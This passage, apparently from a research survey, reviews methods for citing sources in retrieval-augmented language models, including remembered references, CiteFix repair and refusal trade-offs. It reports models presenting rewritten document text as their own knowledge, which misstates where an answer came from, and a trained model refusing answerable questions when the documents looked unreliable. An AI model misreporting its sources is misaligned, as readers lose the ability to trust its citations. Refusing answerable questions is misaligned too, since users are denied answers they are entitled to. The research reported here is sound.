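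In their example, the question is about the capital of the country where the Treaty on European Union was signed. A document gives the place of signing as Maastricht, in the Netherlands. The model adds from memory that the capital is Amsterdam, with a confidence of 0.8. The researchers set such scores for training by having the model write several short documents from memory and counting how many contain the right answer.

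Training helped most when the search failed. When the documents lacked the answer but the model knew it, Llama-3.1-70B answered 75.6% of questions correctly after training, compared with 57.3% when a prompt only described the format. The share of sentences supported by their references rose from 51.6% to 75.7%. The model's stated confidence differed from its accuracy by about 0.09 on average, down from 0.12.

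In this setting, references the model wrote from memory supported their sentences more often than extracts from documents did (90% against 62%). This is unsurprising, since the same model writes both the reference and the sentence. A remembered reference shows readers what the model is relying on, but it is not independent evidence that the claim is true.

The labels are sometimes wrong because, as Shen and colleagues found, models may rewrite a document and present the result as their own knowledge, especially when the document looks unreliable. To estimate how often this happens, they counted "remembered" references that contained the answer to questions the model couldn't answer from memory. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the rate was 5.4% with training and 14.3% with prompting alone. For the larger Llama, the rates were 10.5% and 11.1%.

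Their test doesn't cover the opposite mistake, post-rationalization, where the label points to a document but the answer came from memory. Still, an imperfect label is better than the usual format, where a model can mark a remembered claim only by leaving out the citation.

### Repairing citations afterwards

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) corrects an answer's citations without changing its text. The software, developed for an Amazon product, compares each citation with the retrieved articles and looks for a better match. It can do this by comparing keywords and meanings, using a model trained to measure similarity, or prompting a small language model. The paper reports a relative improvement of 15.46% in overall accuracy, which would raise a score of 74% to about 85%.

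This is a practical way to give readers more useful links. Maheshwari and colleagues also suggest it could let them switch to a smaller model with similar performance, at about a twelfth of the cost and three times the speed.

But repairing a citation can't change how the model produced the sentence. If the model wrote "Berlin" from memory and cited the page about nightlife, the software can replace that link with one to the page about Germany's capital. The new citation supports the claim, but the model didn't use that page to write the sentence.

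Repairing a citation can also hide the source a model used. If a model misreads page A and happens to write something that page B confirms, software that looks for support would move the citation to page B and delete the link to page A.

### Speed, coverage and refusals

Constrained copying took about 6 seconds per answer on long medical documents, and ordinary quoting took about 2. Selecting quotations first requires running the model several times. Context-aware decoding computes two predictions for every token, and the version by Lee and colleagues computes three. Tao and Agrawal couldn't try these methods on GPT-5.2 because its interface doesn't expose the necessary token scores. Reward training takes days on dozens of graphics processors but requires no extra runs when the model answers.

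The designs also differ in how much of an answer they cover. Constrained copying guarantees nothing about the words outside the brackets. When Slobodkin and colleagues had the model select quotations first, every sentence in its answers had a citation, whereas the ALCE prompt left 26.9% of sentences without one. People rated the quotation-first answers slightly less helpful, at 4.5 out of 5 against 4.7, probably because the later steps tend to leave out anything the first step missed.

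Tying answers more closely to sources can also make a model refuse more often, which is good when the sources lack the answer. In such cases, Lee and colleagues' method raised the share of "unknown" replies from 44.1% to 50.0%. Constrained copying, however, made models slightly worse at recognizing unanswerable questions. Llama's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 86.7% when it had a single passage.

Refusals are harder to justify when the documents contain the answer. When Shen and colleagues rewrote their documents in the style of Reddit posts, the trained 8-billion-parameter Llama refused 12.8% of the questions, compared with 0.6% of the same questions when it had the original documents.
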